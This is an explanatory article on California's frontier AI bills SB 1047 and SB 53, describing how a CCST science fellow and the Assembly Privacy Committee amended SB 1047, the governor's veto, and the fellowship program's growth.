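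Sharp grew up in Palo Alto and earned a doctorate in neurobiology at Harvard, according to a CCST flyer on the 2024 class. That class started training in November 2023, so he had probably been with the committee for about six months when the bill arrived.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models," defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the measure developers use for training computation, at a cost above $100 million. Sharp and Tosney estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill would have applied first to the next generation.

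Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol listing the tests the developer would run. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

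Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

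### The committee's amendments

Sharp and Tosney used their analysis to explain what the committee wanted to change, and left the general debate to an earlier Senate analysis. Many of the amendments dealt with wording that would not have done what Wiener intended. Jen Chase had looked for the same kind of problem as the committee's fellow in 2017.

The "limited duty exemption" released developers from the bill's later requirements if they could certify that a model had no dangerous capabilities. But they had to certify this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The California Chamber of Commerce, which wrote for a coalition of trade associations against the bill, called this a catch-22. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to comply in full.

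Another loophole was that the bill exempted "derivative" models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The amendments made developers responsible for derivatives as well as originals.

People who publish open models, which anyone can download and run, feared that the shutdown duty would require developers to be able to switch off other people's copies. The amendments limited the duty to training runs, the model itself, and the derivatives that the developer controls. Developers could also put the shutdown capability in their hardware instead of the model.

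The committee also made smaller fixes. Under the bill, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Sharp and Tosney looked the word up in a dictionary and concluded that it arguably required developers only to try, so the committee replaced it with a flat prohibition. Sharp and Tosney also found that an exception for harms that would be easy to cause without AI might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. The committee narrowed the exception to publicly available information. Sharp and Tosney called this fix imperfect, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

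The bill originally proposed an optional system for accrediting outside auditors. The committee amended it so that, from January 1, 2028, a developer could not use or release a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

### The fine-tuning problem

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. If one company trains a safe model and somebody else fine-tunes it into a dangerous one, lawmakers have to decide who is responsible. Under the version that reached the committee, the original developer was responsible unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power of the original training. The amended bill replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 30%, only slightly above the earlier threshold.

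Sharp and Tosney doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. They compared the amount of data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to start changing a model's behavior. According to leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens.

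The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so tokens can stand in for operations. The middle row below applies the 30% line to GPT-4's reported training data, only as an illustration.

| Training | Tokens | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 13 trillion | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that shifts responsibility | 3.9 trillion | 30% |
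| Fine-tuning that starts to change behavior | 200,000 | 0.0000015% |

On these figures, somebody could fine-tune a model on almost 20 million times the amount of text needed to start changing its behavior, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. This suggests that the threshold had little to do with how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, although the comparison exaggerates the danger, because the change in behavior might only be a new writing style.

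Nobody knew what a better number would be, so the committee gave a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, the power to reset both computing thresholds from 2027 as evidence came in. This was sensible but flawed, because a lower threshold for fine-tuning moves duties from the original developer to whoever does the fine-tuning, and the June text set no minimum cost for that work. If the evidence had led the regulator to lower the threshold far enough, a graduate student with rented computers could have become the legal developer of a frontier model.

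### The final bill and the veto

The committee passed the bill, and the legislature amended it again before approving it at the end of August. The approved version included all five main changes in some form.

| Subject | Committee's version, June 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds | Frontier Model Division can adjust them from 2027 | Government Operations Agency can adjust them from 2027 |
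| Limited duty exemption | Abolished | Abolished |
| Shutdown duty | Only for what the developer controls | Same |
| Copied models | Developer is responsible | Same |
| Outside audits | Certificate required before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |

The final bill also fixed the flaw in the fine-tuning rule by covering fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept the supervisory board that the committee had added and expanded it from five members to nine.

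Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in high-risk settings. Sharp and Tosney had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and that the European Union had set its own threshold at that level. But the regulator could adjust only the bill's computing thresholds. The $100 million minimum was fixed, so dangerous models could have fallen below it as computing became cheaper. Sharp and Tosney acknowledged that the legislature would then have to change the law.

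### "Not onerous"

The most contentious claim in the analysis, on its second page, is that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous." Sharp and Tosney argued that the bill affected only models that cost over $100 million to train, that its risk assessments broadly matched official guidelines and what developers already claimed to do, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. They called the duties "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry.

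The Chamber of Commerce and its allies disagreed with nearly all of this, calling the requirements vague and possibly infeasible. They said the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology. They also objected that developers could be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models, and warned of criminal liability. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the biggest companies.

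Both sides were partly right. A company that can spend $100 million on computing can afford to test the resulting model, and the threshold did protect nearly all startups. But Sharp and Tosney did not estimate the cost of compliance. The warning about criminal liability was accurate, because the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury until the legislature removed that provision. From 2028, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. That requirement was close enough to a license that opponents could reasonably call it one, although Sharp and Tosney wrote that the bill created no licensing regime.

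This is awkward for a fellowship that describes itself as nonpartisan. The usual defense is that an analysis represents the views of the committee and its chair. This one has the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, named at the top. The chief consultant and Sharp both signed it, and it doesn't show who wrote which sentence. A host office directs its fellow's work, as the legislature intended when it approved the program in 2009. CCST can be nonpartisan in how it selects, trains and pays fellows, but it has no control over what they write for a politician.

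That defense is sound but incomplete. The dispute set AI safety groups and a large union against trade associations, and the Senate vote also shows that it was not really between the parties. Sharp and Tosney quoted the opponents at length and accepted some of their criticisms. Still, a trade association whose objections were called misconceptions by a scientist from a neutral council might well wonder how neutral the council was. The analysis could have set out the duties and left members to decide whether they were onerous, without losing anything.

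### Generalists and AI specialists

Sharp was the only one of the 14 fellows in his class who worked for the Privacy Committee. Seven others worked for legislative committees on subjects such as housing, transportation and toxic materials, and six worked in the executive branch. None had a doctorate in computer science. Three had studied neuroscience or neurobiology, and the rest included chemists, environmental engineers and two earth scientists. The doctorate closest to computing was probably one in management science and engineering, held by a fellow who had worked on wildfire risk.

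AAAS, whose congressional fellowship was the model for CCST's, took a different approach in 2023, when it placed AI specialists in US Senate offices. TechCongress similarly places technologists in Congress. According to its *Where They're Serving*, the 2026 group has 15 fellows, with backgrounds including data science and defense technology, who will advise on AI, cybersecurity, export controls and other subjects. The Rockefeller Institute of Government reported that New York's state fellowship has also placed a computer scientist with an Assembly committee, although it was Ways and Means, which deals with the budget.

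The analysis of SB 1047 suggests that a scientist from another field can handle the technical side of an AI bill, at least with an experienced consultant's help. The fine-tuning comparison needed only published figures and some arithmetic. The missing minimum cost, which the comparison left unaddressed, was a drafting problem that a computer scientist could easily have missed too. An AI specialist can start work on such a bill without first learning what fine-tuning is, but the Privacy Committee's bills cover much more than AI, and a fellow there has to help with whatever comes in.

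The committee had enough work for another person. Its *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* names two consultants and a secretary, and reports that 96 bills came to the committee in 2024. It lists 35 AI measures for the two years, only six of which had reached the committee by the end of 2023.

### SB 53 and the 2025 session

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report of June 2025. The Privacy Committee approved a version of it that July but had to hear it again on September 11 because the Assembly had substantially amended it on the floor, according to a hearing transcript (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The official roll call records 12 votes for the bill and one against (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,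 *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Daily Bruin, a student newspaper, 2026), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Only John Bennett signed the analysis for the September hearing, according to an unofficial copy of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). It is unclear whether he was a fellow. He is not among the three staff named in the committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025), but the summary for Sharp's year also omits Sharp. Bennett could have been a fellow from the 2025 class, which began training on November 1, 2024, or a consultant who left before the committee compiled its list.

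Bennett described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor." It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but does not set standards for them to meet. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have set a maximum of at least $10 million for a first violation.

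Little of the Privacy Committee's work on SB 1047 carried over into SB 53. The new bill has no shutdown duty, and the state's technology department can only recommend new thresholds to the legislature. The September amendments removed a requirement for outside audits from 2030, even though the governor's experts had emphasized independent evaluation. The AI company Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that it would formalize what leading developers already did. Sharp and Tosney had said much the same about SB 1047's risk assessments, but Anthropic complained in its letter of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in that bill.

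### The 2026 and 2027 classes

Sharp, a scientist who had worked on the state's first major frontier AI bill, stayed in the legislature after his fellowship, which is the kind of outcome CCST hopes for. He worked in Bauer-Kahan's personal office and then returned to the committee's permanent staff as a senior consultant. Bauer-Kahan announced his return to cheers at a hearing on March 25, 2026, and called him "our former science fellow," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

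By June 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Committee Staff* page listed a new CCST science fellow, Kate Davis, alongside Sharp. The bills before the committee that spring included AB 1898, which would make employers give workers 90 days' notice before using AI tools to monitor or manage them. Its author, Assembly member Nick Schultz, thanked the committee's staff for amendments that addressed some of the opponents' concerns. The committee also took up *AB 1542* (2026), a bill on sensitive personal information. It is unclear whether Davis worked on either bill.

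CCST now advertises AI as an area of work to attract applicants. Its flyer for the 2026 class, which began training on November 3, 2025, lists "Artificial Intelligence + Cybersecurity" second, after energy and the environment, among the areas where fellows can make an impact. CCST offered that class a base salary of $68,640.

The 2027 class earns a base salary of $70,304, about 2.4% more. Vanderbilt University's *CCST Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (2026) lists the class's dates as November 2, 2026, to October 31, 2027. The class can have up to 15 fellows, according to a notice on the jobs site of INCOSE, a systems engineering society. If the class follows the usual calendar, its members are moving into their host offices this December.

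### Teaching the rest of the staff

In July 2025, CCST also launched the Legislative Academy on AI, which aims to give legislative staff who are not fellows a basic understanding of the technology and the policy questions it raises. Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to support California policymakers* (2025) lists the funders as Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay's founder, which is CCST's partner, and the Kapor Foundation, an additional collaborator. The academy can reach many offices at once, including those that ask for a fellow and don't get one, though it doesn't give a committee an extra analyst for a year as a fellowship does.
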